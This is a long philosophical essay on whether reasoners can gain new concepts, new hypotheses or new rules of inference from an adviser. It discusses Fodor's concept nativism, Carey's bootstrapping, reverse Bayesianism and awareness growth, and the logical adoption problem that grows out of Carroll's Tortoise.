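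The reply is correct about Cl(K). None of these conclusions needed a new axiom, a new rule or even a new concept. Help with deduction also cannot settle every mathematical question. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent set of axioms that a computer could list and that includes enough arithmetic leaves some statements neither provable nor refutable. If the woman accepts only such axioms and what she can prove from them, her adviser cannot settle those statements for her.

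However, a conclusion that a reasoner could reach in principle may be impossible to reach in practice. *Semantic Information and the Trivialization of Logic* (2013) suggests that real reasoners with growing resources can come ever closer to an ideal one. That gives the ideal a clear meaning, but nobody could fill in a truth table with more rows than there are atoms in the observable universe. A person therefore learns something when she checks a short proof of what such a table would have shown.

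Hempel's reply also gives the woman no reason to distrust what she has learned. A proof is an excellent reason to change one's mind. In the argument, novel combination is one of the ways to change a mind without adding anything new, which can make it sound like a second-best substitute for a reason. If she checks the proof and changes her mind, she can endorse the change by the standards she already had, even if she wonders why her adviser chose to show her that proof.

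Banks and websites rely on the difference between what can be worked out in principle and what can be worked out in practice. A common form of encryption uses a public number that is the product of two large primes, and anyone who finds the primes can read the secret messages. The primes follow from the number by arithmetic, but if the number is large enough, no known method would let a thief with an ordinary computer find them. If somebody told the thief one of the primes, he could check it with a single division and then read the messages.

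## New concepts and new hypotheses

The woman with the savings can check a proof using only concepts she already has, but her adviser might also want to give her a new one. For example, restaurant owners watch their *prime cost*, which is their total spending on food, drink and staff. Once she has this concept, she can ask how much of her brother's takings go on prime cost, a question that had not occurred to her before.

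In *Radical Concept Nativism*, Laurence and Margolis (2002) describe concepts as the building blocks of thought. Someone who has the concept of chocolate can think about chocolate, want it and set out to buy some. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued for more than thirty years that people do not learn most of their concepts, and eventually that they learn none. If he was right, a reasoner cannot learn a new concept from an honest adviser.

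### Fodor's argument

Fodor liked to discuss a standard psychology experiment in which an experimenter shows a woman cards with coloured shapes, asks her which are "flurg", and tells her after each answer whether she was right. Suppose "flurg" means green. She may first guess that it means circular, then discover that a green square is flurg too, and eventually settle on green. Fodor's argument about such cases has three premises and a conclusion.

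1. To learn a concept, a person must test a hypothesis about which things fall under it.
2. To test a hypothesis, she must be able to think it.
3. To think the correct hypothesis, she must already have the concept.
4. So anyone in a position to learn a concept already has it, and nobody learns one.

On this view, the woman has learned what a word means but not the concept green, because she needed that concept to make the correct guess. The argument is Meno's dilemma applied to concepts rather than knowledge.

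The first premise depends on a distinction between learning a concept and merely acquiring it. If a blow to the head gave someone the concept of a carburettor, she would have acquired it without learning it. Fodor thought that learning requires experiences that provide evidence for what the learner acquires, and hypothesis testing was the only process he could see that fitted this description.

In *The Language of Thought* (1975), Fodor allowed an exception. The woman with the savings can build the concept of prime cost from concepts she already has, such as food, staff and cost, so she can form a hypothesis about it even if she didn't have the concept before. She can't build a *primitive* concept this way, because it has no simpler concepts as parts. How much people can learn therefore depends on how many of their concepts have parts.

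In a 1981 essay, Fodor argued that hardly any one-word concepts can be defined in terms of simpler ones. His best-known example is the verb "paint". It cannot just mean "cover with paint", because an exploding paint factory covers the bystanders with paint but does not paint them. The definition still fails if it requires a person to do the covering, because someone who kicks over a bucket of paint and covers her shoes has not painted them. It also fails if it requires the person to do so on purpose, because Michelangelo deliberately covered the Sistine ceiling with paint, but what he painted was a picture on it. Fodor concluded that nearly all one-word concepts are innate, including that of a carburettor, although he admitted that he was not convinced.

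Fodor's version of the argument in his 2008 book, *LOT 2*, does not depend on whether concepts have parts. Suppose "flurg" means green or triangular. A person who tests that hypothesis is already thinking of things as green or triangular, so by Fodor's standard she already has the concept, even though it has parts. The same is true of prime cost. Rule and Piantadosi (2025) report in *The End of Radical Concept Nativism* that he now held that "the whole notion of concept learning is per se confused". But he no longer inferred that concepts are innate. He suggested that people learn what a typical example is like, and that their brains then produce the concept by a biological process that involves no reasoning.

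An objector who finds hidden parts in the concept of painting therefore damages the earlier argument and leaves the 2008 one alone.

### Learning without testing

In *Learning Matters*, Margolis and Laurence (2011) reject the first premise, that learning a concept requires proposing a hypothesis and looking for evidence. Someone who has only ever seen white swans forms the concept of a black swan by seeing one. A logic student forms the concept of a valid argument when her lecturer explains that the conclusion must be true if the premises are. Neither has to test a hypothesis, any more than someone learning a telephone number does.

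Fodor could answer that in these cases a person gets a concept without learning it. Margolis and Laurence reply that these cases are nothing like a blow to the head, which would produce a useful concept only by a miracle. Sight and the understanding of speech reliably produce concepts that fit what is in front of the person or what someone has told her. Margolis and Laurence think this reliability is enough to count as learning, even if she never weighs any evidence.

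Margolis and Laurence also argue that testing a hypothesis need not be circular. A dancer who has missed a class watches the others do Maxwell's Rant, a Scottish country dance with a long sequence of moves. She corrects her idea of it each time she watches, until she realises that she has left out only one move near the end. She is now sure what the dance is, though she has not yet run through the full sequence in her mind. When she does, she forms a new concept for which she already had all her evidence. If she were less sure and watched once more to check, they would say that her learning was an extended event that included both forming and confirming the concept.

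These concepts all have parts. For primitive concepts, Laurence and Margolis start from Fodor's own theory of what makes a concept about dogs. He held that a concept is about dogs because dogs cause people to think it, and that other things, such as a large cat on a dark night, cause them to think it only because dogs do. Nobody needs a definition to have this causal relation to dogs, so the question is how a child could come to have it.

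On one account of how people acquire new concepts, a learner sees a dog, starts using a new mental symbol for it, and stores information about its shape, sound and movement. She also assumes that things of this kind share some hidden nature, which helps her exclude toy dogs. Experiments give some support to both parts. Barbara Landau and her colleagues showed three-year-olds an object, called it a "dax", and then asked which other objects were daxes. The children accepted 95% of those with the same shape and 60% of those with a different one. Susan Gelman and Henry Wellman found that four- and five-year-olds were more likely to say that a dog had stopped being a dog if it lost its insides than if it lost its fur.

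Cain (2013), in *Learning, Concept Acquisition and Psychological Essentialism*, accepts that a child could learn a primitive concept this way but doubts that children do. He argues that a liquid is milk because an animal produces it to feed its young, so a laboratory liquid with the same water, fats and proteins would not be milk. A child who looks at a glass of milk and thinks "that kind of stuff" has not settled whether she means the chemistry or the origin, and she has little evidence about which one adults mean. This is a serious problem for a child who has to work alone. The woman with the savings can ask her adviser what he means, though he has to answer in terms she understands.

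### Children and the number words

The psychologist Susan Carey has given the most detailed account of how people might acquire concepts that go beyond their old ones. She calls the process *bootstrapping*, and her main example is how children learn what number words mean.

A child of about two can often recite "one, two, three, four, five" without knowing what the words mean. She can also keep track of up to three or four objects by using a separate mental symbol for each. Over the next year or more, she learns to hand over one toy when asked for one, then two, then three, but she grabs a handful when asked for five. Eventually she notices that moving to the next word in the list goes with adding one more object to the set. She extends the pattern to the rest of the list and can now think about exactly seven things, which neither reciting the list nor tracking small sets allowed her to do.

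Critics say that this is circular, because to notice the pattern the child must be able to think that the next word means one more, and that thought seems to contain the concept Carey wants to explain. The philosopher Georges Rey accepts that bootstrapping may increase "functioning psychological expressive power" (quoted by Rule and Piantadosi), but not the range of things the child's mind could in principle represent. Lance Rips and his colleagues raised another difficulty in 2006. The first few number words fit many patterns, including one in which the numbers return to the start after ten, so something in the child must already favour the right pattern.

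The critics have shown that the child must start with the means to build the concept of seven, but not that she had already built it. Rule and Piantadosi add that Carey does not specify which analogies a child can draw, which makes the critics' charge hard to settle.

The child accepts the word list from other people before she understands it. At that age she repeats what adults recite, so the list passes the filter as a string of sounds. It later gives her a way of thinking that she could not have used to judge the list when she first heard it.

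### Thinking a thought by luck

Deigan (2021), in *Don't Trust Fodor's Guide in Monte Carlo*, allows that learning a concept means testing a hypothesis and that the hypothesis must involve the concept, but he denies that a person who thinks a thought must already have been able to think it. A terrible golfer who hits a hole-in-one thanks to a tree and a gust of wind still lacks the ability to hit one. Similarly, a student who draws ball 58 from a bag of 10,000 had no ability to draw that ball. Fodor held that a person has a concept if she is *able* to think of things under it, so someone who thinks of them by luck may not yet have the concept.

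Luck of this kind may play a part in ordinary learning. Some cognitive scientists believe that people explore hypotheses at random, because there are too many to consider in turn. In a model that Tomer Ullman, Noah Goodman and Joshua Tenenbaum published in 2012, a child begins with the theory that some objects are magnets, which attract each other, and that the rest do nothing. A random change to the theory may add a third class of objects, which magnets attract but which do not attract each other. If the new theory fits what she has seen better than the old one, as it will if she has been playing with magnets and paper clips, she keeps it and makes further changes to it. Deigan argues that she becomes able to think of things as magnetic whenever she needs to only after she has kept the new theory, so she gains that ability by testing a hypothesis.

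Ullman and his colleagues concede that, in one sense, their learner had every concept from the start, because its rules for generating theories define all the theories it could consider. Deigan thinks they concede too much. A person who knows English can produce sentences that nobody has ever represented, and she can have this general ability without being able to produce each particular sentence.

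The weak point in Fodor's argument is the word "able". Deigan admits that someone might define a technical sense in which anyone who does a thing was able to do it, and that Fodor's argument would then succeed. But a person could have a concept in that sense and almost never think of it. A parent who says "some things stick to magnets but not to each other" can spare a child thousands of random changes, and the child gains something even if she was always able, in the technical sense, to have that thought.

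### What a universal language can already express

Fodor also claims in his 1975 book that nobody can learn a language that expresses more than the one she already has. The concepts a person could build from a given stock behave like a reasoner's reach, because adding one of them to the stock doesn't change which concepts she can build. This is the closure premise applied to concepts instead of beliefs.

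Rule and Piantadosi accept the claim but argue that it does not rule out learning. In 1936 Alan Turing described simple machines that read and write symbols on a tape according to a table of rules. He showed that one of them is *universal*, meaning it can do what any other can once it has read a description of that machine's rules. Most modern programming languages are also universal. Any procedure a computer could follow can be written in them as a finite arrangement of a few basic instructions, so adding new instructions can make a program shorter but cannot make a new computation possible.

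Such a language can therefore express every computable concept, including those nobody has thought of. A program for picking out restaurants with a dangerously high prime cost was a possible string of symbols before restaurants existed, just as every novel is a possible string of letters. To use the program, someone still has to find it among the alternatives. Even with the language, choosing one 100-bit string from all the others of that length takes 100 yes-or-no decisions.

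Rule and Piantadosi think that human minds are universal too, partly because people can learn to use universal languages and reason about them. If so, learning cannot add to what a mind can express in principle, and it makes no sense to demand that it do so. But real minds have limited memory, so learning can extend what they can express in practice. For example, a mind that can combine only five symbols at once cannot form a concept that needs six. But if it builds two groups of three and names each group, it can combine the two names. In much the same way, the reasoner with only two steps gained a conclusion when someone told it C.

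Rule and Piantadosi also challenge Fodor's claim that most concepts have no parts. The letter A in a computer's memory consists of bits, though not of smaller letters. If the mind is a computer, the concept of a dog must likewise consist of simpler computations, even if none of those is a concept. This undermines the 1981 argument, in which Fodor inferred from the failure of definitions that these concepts have no parts. Rule and Piantadosi agree that it does not affect the 2008 argument.

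Against that one, they propose that having a concept is a matter of degree:

degree of possession of c = T(c) − R(c)

T(c) is the information needed to specify the concept c, and R(c) is the information the learner must still get from outside to represent it. Rule and Piantadosi illustrate this with word processors and the text of *The Hobbit*, which they estimate at 587,000 bits. A program with only a keyboard has to get nearly all of that from the typist. One with an unlabelled button for each of the 19 chapters needs only the right order, which is about 57 bits. One with a button for each of about 4,850 sentences needs about 52,000 bits. (Rule and Piantadosi give 36,316, but they seem to have calculated this figure with natural logarithms, which do not give bits.) All three programs can display the same texts, yet the one with chapter buttons clearly has more of *The Hobbit* in it than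 the one with only a keyboard.

On this measure, a person learns a concept whenever experience reduces the information she still needs from outside. Adjusting her beliefs, which is all Fodor thought she was doing, affects this amount because a hypothesis she considers likely takes less information to pick out.

The measure does not distinguish good changes from bad ones, since a lucky blow to the head could also reduce R(c). Rule and Piantadosi answer that Bayesian learning is a rational way of reducing it. This shows that learning is possible, but we still have to judge separately whether a given change was rational. Their argument also assumes that a concept is only a computation. On Fodor's theory of what concepts are about, the concept of a dog needs a causal link to dogs, which no arrangement of instructions can guarantee.

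Even so, they have identified an ambiguity in Fodor's conclusion. "She already has the concept" may mean that she could build it from what she has, or that she has built it and can use it. A universal mind has every computable concept in the first sense. When a person tests a hypothesis about prime cost, she has that concept in the second sense, but she may not have had it in that sense the day before.

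### Possibilities missing from the prior

A person may have all the concepts she needs for a hypothesis and still never have considered it. Suppose the restaurant's takings fell last winter. The woman has thought of two explanations, bad weather and poor cooking, and gives them credences of 0.6 and 0.4. Her adviser suggests that somebody may have been stealing from the till. She knows what theft is, but she had not considered it as an explanation. Philosophers and economists call such a change *awareness growth*.

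She cannot use conditionalization to find her new credence in theft, because she had no earlier credence in theft to update on the evidence. This is different from having considered theft and given it a credence of 0. Her credences in weather and cooking also already add up to 1, which leaves none for theft.

Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, propose a way to make room. She should reduce her old credences in proportion, so that their ratio stays the same. If she gives theft 0.2, the other 0.8 goes to the old explanations:

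weather: 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48

cooking: 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32

Weather is still one and a half times as likely as cooking. If she later rules theft out, ordinary conditionalization gives 0.48/0.8 = 0.6 for weather and 0.32/0.8 = 0.4 for cooking, which are her original probabilities. The name comes from the fact that adding theft as a possibility reverses this conditionalization.

Karni and Vierø derive their theory from assumptions about choice, including that a person's ranking of lotteries does not change when she becomes aware of new courses of action. An earlier version of *Reverse Bayesianism* separates two kinds of discovery. A person may become aware of an action or outcome she had never considered, which enlarges the set of possibilities. Or she may discover that a known action can lead to a known outcome, and so take seriously an event she had treated as having no chance of happening.

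### Cases where the ratios should change

In a counterexample from the philosopher Anna Mahtani, a guest hears someone singing in the shower. He is staying with Bob, who rents a room from a landlord living in the same flat. The guest thinks the singer is equally likely to be Bob or the landlord, and since Bob is the only tenant he knows of, he also gives "a tenant is singing" a credence of 0.5. Then he realizes there might be another tenant. If he gives a credence of 0.2 to that other tenant being the singer and keeps Bob and the landlord equal, each of them gets 0.4. "A tenant is singing" then gets 0.6, which no longer equals his credence in "the landlord is singing". He can keep both ratios fixed only by giving the other tenant 0.

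A defender can apply the rule only to the most specific possibilities, such as Bob's singing, and derive the credences in broader claims from those. That works here, but the defender then needs a principled way to decide which descriptions are specific enough.

Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson describe a man whose partner says she is working late. He sees her go into his best friend's house and concludes that the two are having an affair. Another friend suggests that they may be planning him a surprise party, a possibility he had not considered. He should now doubt the affair, and also think it less likely relative to innocent friendship than he did before. Suppose he began at 0.8 for an affair and 0.2 for friendship, and now gives the party 0.5. Keeping the ratio at 4 to 1 would leave 0.4 for the affair and 0.1 for friendship. The defender can again reply that the 0.1 covers only friendship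 without a party, and that friendship in general has risen to 0.6.

Another of their examples is harder to repair in this way. A man is wondering whether his local cinema is showing a thriller or a comedy, and thinks them equally likely. The film will be in French or German, and he realises that his enjoyment will depend on whether the language is simple or difficult. The cinema's owner is simple-minded and probably prefers simple language, which the man associates with thrillers. Suppose he gives simple language a credence of 0.8, and thinks that three-quarters of films in simple language are thrillers but only a quarter of those in difficult language are. His credence in a thriller should then be 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.65. Drawing a new distinction among the films he already had in mind has changed how likely they are relative to each other, even though he has added no new kind of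 film.

A defender might split this into two stages: the man first draws the distinction, leaving the ratio unchanged, and then treats the owner's tastes as evidence. But the man may have known the owner for years without seeing that the owner's tastes were relevant. Keeping the ratios fixed seems a sensible default when a new possibility doesn't affect how the old ones compare, and a poor rule otherwise.

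### The catch-all

The woman could have prepared for surprises by giving some credence to what the philosopher Abner Shimony called a *catch-all* hypothesis, which is that none of the hypotheses on her list is true. She might have given 0.48 to weather, 0.32 to cooking and 0.2 to "something I haven't thought of". When her adviser mentions theft, she can move perhaps 0.15 from the catch-all to theft and leave her credences in weather and cooking unchanged.

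The difficulty is that nobody knows what evidence to expect from a hypothesis that nobody has formulated. Suppose she also knows that the restaurant bought as much food last winter as it usually does. She thinks this had a probability of 0.1 if the weather kept customers away, and 0.1 if the cooking did. Let x be its probability on the catch-all. Before anyone mentions theft, her credence in weather should be

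0.048 / (0.08 + 0.2x)

which could be anything from 0.6, if x is 0, to about 0.17, if x is 1. She has no obvious way to choose.

Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn developed *open-minded Bayesianism* to deal with this. In one version, the reasoner gives the catch-all no number. She assumes, for all her credences, that the truth is among the hypotheses she has formulated, so 0.6 for weather means 0.6 *if* the cause was weather or cooking. When a new hypothesis arrives, she changes the assumption. In the other version, she includes the catch-all in her calculations but uses symbols such as x for the quantities she doesn't know.

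In both versions she can then apply evidence that she already had to the new hypothesis. If someone was stealing from the till, the kitchen would have bought as much food as usual, so she gives that evidence a probability of 0.9 on theft. Her credence in theft becomes

0.135 / (0.215 + 0.05x)

which lies between about 0.51 and 0.63 whatever x is. A fact that she had known all along, and that neither of her explanations fitted well, now supports a third. She does have to choose the 0.15 as if she had not yet seen how well theft fits that fact, or she will count the fact twice.

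### Whether the old policy can approve the new credence

Suppose she has no catch-all and gives theft a credence of 0.2. If her reasoning policy consisted only of her old credences and conditionalization, it would give her no grounds to accept or reject that figure. Reverse Bayesianism doesn't provide the figure either, since it only determines how to divide the remaining 0.8 among her old hypotheses.

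But her policy includes more than that. She may know roughly how often restaurant staff steal, and whether her adviser's suggestions usually turn out to be right. Once she understands the suggestion, she can use this knowledge to decide whether 0.2 is reasonable. She could not have approved that particular change in advance without thinking of theft, but she could have approved a general practice, such as taking overlooked explanations seriously in proportion to how common they are.

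People can even plan for discoveries that they cannot describe. Karni and Vierø (2016) model decision makers who have beliefs about how likely they are to meet unknown consequences and put a value on them, although they cannot imagine these consequences and some may not exist. The woman might keep part of her savings in the bank for this sort of reason.

A general practice can also leave her open to exploitation. Suppose she gives 0.2 to each new possibility and scales down the rest. An adviser who names ten disasters one after another would reduce her combined credence in weather and cooking from 1 to 0.8^10, or about 0.11, without offering any evidence. Each disaster really could happen, so the filter would accept them all. Reserving 0.2 for a catch-all hypothesis would protect her better, because the ten disasters together could take no more than 0.2 until she had evidence for one of them.

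The argument that nothing new can get through allowed three explanations for a change of mind, and awareness growth does not fit any of them well. The adviser did select theft from the many things he could have mentioned, but that does not explain why mentioning it should affect her. Non-rational influence seems the wrong description, since theft explains the food purchases better than anything she had thought of. Novel combination comes closest, because she already had the concepts of a till and a thief. But it does not follow from her beliefs that anybody stole anything, so she has gained a question she can now use her evidence to answer, rather than a new conclusion.

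Someone could stretch "novel combination" to include any hypothesis made of familiar concepts. The term would then cover the hypothesis of theft, but not a primitive concept of the kind that Laurence and Margolis describe. It would still not explain how she should arrive at a credence of 0.2.

The argument may work better for an ideal reasoner. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior that gives some credence to every computable hypothesis, and more to those with shorter programs. A reasoner who started with this prior would have left out no computable hypothesis, so an adviser could not help her by suggesting one. But no computer can calculate the prior exactly, and the woman had thought of only two explanations for a bad winter, so an adviser could still help her by suggesting another.

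## Whether a new rule of inference can be accepted by argument

The woman with the savings can use rules she already follows to assess her adviser's suggestion of theft. If he thinks she lacks a good rule of inference, he could state the rule and try to persuade her that it is correct. Lewis Carroll published a short dialogue in 1895 in which this approach fails.

### Carroll's Tortoise

In Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, Achilles and the Tortoise discuss two premises and a conclusion about a triangle.

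- A: Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- B: The two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- Z: The two sides of this triangle are equal to each other.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but does not infer Z, and it challenges Achilles to make it do so. Achilles asks it to accept C, the premise that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise accepts C and still does not infer Z. It first wants to add D, the premise that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true, and then a similar premise, E. When Carroll's narrator returns some months later, Achilles is still writing in his nearly full notebook. The Tortoise has counted a thousand and one steps and expects several million more.

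Achilles keeps supplying premises, but the Tortoise needs to make an inference. To get from A, B and C to Z, the Tortoise has to use *modus ponens*, the rule for inferring Q from P and "if P then Q". The reasoner with only two steps uses the same rule. If a reasoner has no rules, accepting C adds only C to what it can reach.

Abeles and Moktefi (2017) report in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, an introduction to the dialogue, that nobody published a reply in Carroll's lifetime, although logicians had responded at once to a paradox he published the year before. The philosopher W. V. Quine later used the regress to argue against the view that logic is true by convention. He pointed out in 1936 that such a convention covers infinitely many statements, so people need logic to work out what it implies about any one of them (Cohnitz and Nicolai, *How to Adopt a Logic*, 2021).

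### The adoption problem

In 1951 Quine proposed that people could revise the laws of logic for the same sorts of reasons they revise scientific hypotheses. Saul Kripke replied in lectures in 1974 that Quine's own objection to basing logic on conventions counted against this proposal. One of the lectures was published as *The Question of Logic* (2024). Romina Birman, who then published as Romina Padró, developed Kripke's argument and named it the *adoption problem*. People cannot start using a basic rule of inference by accepting a statement of it, and they have no need to adopt a rule they already use.

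Birman (2023), in *The Adoption Problem and the Epistemology of Logic*, divides adoption into two phases. A person first accepts a logical principle and then, in virtue of having accepted it, develops a practice of inferring by it. Someone who accepts the principle but starts inferring by it only because of a fall has therefore not adopted it.

Her example is Harry, who has never used *universal instantiation*, the rule that lets a reasoner go from a claim about all things of a kind to a claim about one of them. Harry believes that all ravens are black and knows that there is a raven in a closed box, but has no opinion about its colour. A friend he trusts tells him that every universal statement implies each of its instances, and he accepts this. Fiore (2022), in *What the Adoption Problem Does Not Show*, sets out the reasoning Harry would need to apply this principle, roughly as follows.

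1. If you accept a universal statement, accept each of its instances.
2. So if you accept the universal statement "All ravens are black", accept each of its instances.
3. You do accept it.
4. So accept each of its instances.
5. So if "This raven is black" is one of its instances, accept "This raven is black".
6. It is one of its instances.
7. So accept "This raven is black".

Harry cannot get from line 1 to line 2, because line 1 is about all universal statements and line 2 is about one of them. He would have the same problem getting from line 4 to line 5. His friend has given him a true and relevant principle, but he can use it only if he already has the ability it was meant to give him. Someone who lacked modus ponens would have the same trouble, since the other steps in the list use that rule.

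Finn (2019) explains in *Limiting logical pluralism* why universal instantiation and modus ponens cause the difficulty. Every rule of inference has the form "whenever you have premises like these, you may draw a conclusion like that". Because the rule is general, applying it to a case takes universal instantiation, and because it is conditional, drawing the conclusion takes modus ponens. Finn calls these two rules "self-governing" because they have the same form as the inferences they govern.

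Hearing the principle might simply cause Harry to see that the raven is black. Defenders of the adoption problem would ask how this differs from taking a pill with the same effect. They want to know whether accepting the principle could give him a reason to infer differently, and a cause that is not a reason would not show that it could.

Fairbank and Hlobil (2025), in *The Adoption Problem in the Philosophy of Logic*, reconstruct the problem as four claims that cannot all be true.

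- *Rationality*: a person rationally adopts a principle only if she could not already infer by it, and begins to do so in virtue of accepting it.
- *Inference Dependence*: accepting a principle can have this effect only if she can reason from the principle as a premise and then make the ordinary inference that depends on that reasoning.
- *Fundamentality*: for some principles, reasoning from the principle requires the very rule that it states.
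- *Logical Choice*: people can rationally adopt every logical principle.

Harry's case shows how Rationality, Inference Dependence and Fundamentality together rule out Logical Choice. Finn accepts that result for universal instantiation and modus ponens. Other philosophers keep Logical Choice by rejecting one of those three claims, or argue that the changes of logic that people care about never involve a fundamental principle.

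### Rules that a reasoner can adopt

The adoption problem does not arise for most rules. Cohnitz and Nicolai imagine a man who never infers "something is white" from "this piece of paper is white". A friend tells him that if a description is true of a particular thing, then it is true of something. He can apply this to the paper by replacing "a description" with "white" and then using modus ponens. Neither step requires the rule he is learning.

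Fiore gives a similar example with a stranger rule. Carrie uses universal instantiation and modus ponens but has never inferred a statement of the form "x or y" from x alone. Her teacher uses a truth table to persuade her that whoever accepts x should accept "x or y", for any y. She applies this to her own name and accepts "My name is Carrie or 0 = 1". If she trusts the teacher enough, she can do the same with rules that seem wrong to her, such as the classical rule that anything follows from a contradiction. Fiore concludes that, despite the adoption problem, people can revise how they reason by accepting a principle and drawing its consequences.

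Carroll's regress therefore shows that a reasoner cannot hold all her rules as premises, but she can hold some of them that way. Carrie could not have derived her new principle from what she believed, and once she accepts it she can derive conclusions that she could not derive before. A defender of the view that a reasoner can learn nothing new from inputs she would already accept could object that Carrie still has her old rules and has only gained a premise. That fairly describes the first few times she uses the principle, but after some practice she will probably go straight from x to "x or y" without thinking of it, and she will then have a new rule in the full sense.

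Cohnitz and Nicolai go further and argue that real people already have what they need to adopt any rule that matters. Someone who understands "Sam kisses Martin" also understands "Martin kisses Sam", because she can take a sentence apart and put other words into its pattern. Cohnitz and Nicolai think Harry needs only this skill, which they call schematic substitution, to get from line 1 to line 2. If so, nobody who can speak a language and has some form of modus ponens is in Harry's position.

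Fiore objects that putting particular sentences into a general pattern is already a limited form of universal instantiation, so a person who could do it would not count as adopting the rule by Birman's definition. But he thinks the definition is too strict for deciding whether people can revise their logic. His example is Barry, who instantiates only general claims about statements. From "All contradictions are false" Barry infers that a particular contradiction is false, but from "All ravens are black" he infers nothing about any raven. When Barry accepts the principle of universal instantiation, he begins to draw conclusions about ravens, because the general claims he has to instantiate along the way are about statements. Fiore calls this *weak adoption*, in which a person who has regularly failed to follow a rule in some kind of case now follows it there because she accepted it.

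Anyone an adviser is likely to meet is more like Barry than Harry. Suppose the woman applies general truths about business to strangers' restaurants but never to her brother's. Her adviser can point out that "most new restaurants lose money in their first year" applies to her brother's restaurant too. She already has the rule, and an argument can lead her to use it in a case where she had not been using it.

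### Guidance without inference

Harry's difficulty arises only if he must reason from a statement of the rule in order to follow it. Boghossian and Wright (2024), in *Kripke, Quine, the ‘Adoption Problem’ and the Empirical Conception of Logic*, reject this version of the problem. If following any rule took an inference, and every inference consisted in following a rule, each inference would require another before it, and nobody could ever finish. Anyone who thinks that inferring is following a rule must therefore allow that people follow some rules without an inference. Boghossian and Wright give the example of a tennis player who decides to go to the net after his first serve and stay back after his second. He seems able to act on this decision throughout the match without repeatedly working out what it requires.

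They also question whether Harry must already be capable of universal instantiation. Even if applying the principle involves universal instantiation, he might acquire that ability when he hears the principle and first applies it. They see no argument in the earlier literature that he must have had the ability beforehand.

Boghossian and Wright then construct a different problem that avoids both assumptions. Harry understands the word "all" well enough to look at a tray and correctly report that all the biscuits on it are chocolate fingers, but nothing in his understanding commits him to instantiating. When his friend states the rule, the statement contains "all" or an equivalent such as "every", which Harry can only interpret as he already does. If his understanding of "all" had contained the commitment, he would be discovering something he was already bound by, like a person who realises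 for the first time that if A is taller than B and B is taller than C, then A is taller than C. Because his understanding doesn't contain it, he doesn't learn what is new in the rule from his friend's words. The same difficulty arises for any logical word that people have to use in stating its own rules.

This resembles Fodor's argument about concepts, with "all" in place of "flurg". It is harder to answer than the original adoption problem, because it would still apply even if Harry could follow rules without inferring anything from them. However, it assumes that Harry has only the statement to learn from. He might accept a sentence that he only half understands and learn the rest of its meaning by using it, as Carey's child does with the number words.

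### Training

Devitt and Roberts (2023), in *Changing Our Logic*, propose that a reasoner learn a new rule of inference by practice. They regard inference as a skill, drawing on psychologists' distinction between knowing that something is true and knowing how to do something. An old mechanical calculator adds correctly because of how its parts fit together, although it contains no statement of the rules of addition. Devitt and Roberts think people probably follow rules of inference in the same way. A description of a skill can help a learner only by giving her instructions to practise. For example, an athlete may read how to do the Fosbury Flop, in which a high jumper goes over the bar backwards, but she still has to jump many times before she can do it.

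They expected Harry to be able to train himself in the same way and found that he could not. He could tell himself, "Infer an instance from a universal claim you believe". But this instruction does not specify when to make the inference, so he would draw pointless conclusions at random moments and miss the ones he needed. If he adds "whenever you want to know about a particular thing of that kind", the instruction becomes general and conditional, and he needs something very like universal instantiation and modus ponens to follow it.

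A coach can solve this by choosing when Harry should draw each inference. Suppose Harry believes that all the animals in a certain film talk and that Alex is an animal in the film, and he wants to know about Alex. The coach says, "Infer that Alex talks", and Harry does. The coach repeats this with many other examples, always giving simple instructions that Harry can follow without applying a general rule. Eventually Harry draws such conclusions without help.

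Birman excludes training from her definition of adoption by requiring Harry's acceptance of the principle to be his "sole reason and explanation" for inferring as he does. Devitt and Roberts answer that by this standard nobody could learn any skill from a description of it, since practice is always part of the explanation. They and Birman agree about most of what would happen to Harry but disagree about what counts as rational adoption. Birman is right that Harry cannot reach the conclusion about the raven from the principle alone, but he may still have good reason to hire a coach to train him, as Devitt and Roberts say.

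Devitt and Roberts concede that the training is largely "arational", meaning that reasons play little part in it. On their account, Harry is rational in deciding to learn the rule and in using its description to do so, but he then acquires it mostly through repetition. He could also choose brain surgery for the same reason, but they find that a less interesting way to acquire a rule because he would not be learning anything.

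Repetition can instil unsound habits as well as sound ones, so a coach could use the same method to teach Harry a bad rule, such as inferring from "All ravens are black" and "Pip is black" that Pip is a raven. If the coach chose only examples in which the black animal was a raven, every conclusion he asked Harry to draw would be true. Harry trusts the coach and would accept each one, so the filter would not protect him. Having already accepted the correct principle would not help him either, unless he could tell that the drills did not match it.

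A learner could protect himself by testing the habit on cases that the coach had not chosen. If he applied the bad rule to a black cat, he would soon see that something was wrong. This check uses observation and his other rules, so it becomes more useful as his reasoning improves. A beginner therefore has to rely heavily on his teacher.

Devitt and Roberts point out that our ancestors drew inferences for millions of years before anybody stated a principle of logic. On their view, people's most basic rules of inference come largely from evolution and from picking up what works, as a child learns to throw. People did not need to accept an argument to get these rules, and they could not have followed one before they had any rules.

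### Dropping a rule

Giving up a rule seems easier than gaining one, because it does not require learning to make a new inference. Suppose the woman reasons that restaurants have losses before they fail, that her brother's restaurant has had a loss, and that it will therefore fail. Her adviser replies that restaurants that fail also have kitchens, and so does her brother's. She can see by her own standards that this argument is bad and that it has the same form as hers. She then has a reason to drop the rule behind both, although she may need practice to break the habit. Devitt and Roberts observe that people who know about common errors of reasoning try to avoid them and only sometimes succeed.

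Most of the changes that logicians have seriously proposed also involve giving something up. Intuitionist logicians, for example, drop the classical law that every statement is either true or not true. Cohnitz and Nicolai explain that if people who reason classically with "and", "or", "not" and "if" added any general rule for these words that their present rules do not already yield, they could derive every statement. They therefore have little choice but to drop rules if they want to change their logic. Dropping a rule reduces what a reasoner can derive, so the argument that nothing can extend what she can derive gives no reason to think that she cannot be argued out of a rule.

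The exceptions are again universal instantiation and modus ponens. Boghossian and Wright imagine that Harry, now an adult who uses both, keeps running into trouble with a scientific theory. He comes to believe that he will avoid such trouble if he stops using the two rules altogether. To act on this belief in a particular case, he would have to apply a general claim to that case and draw the conclusion of a conditional, so he would need both of the rules he was trying to give up.

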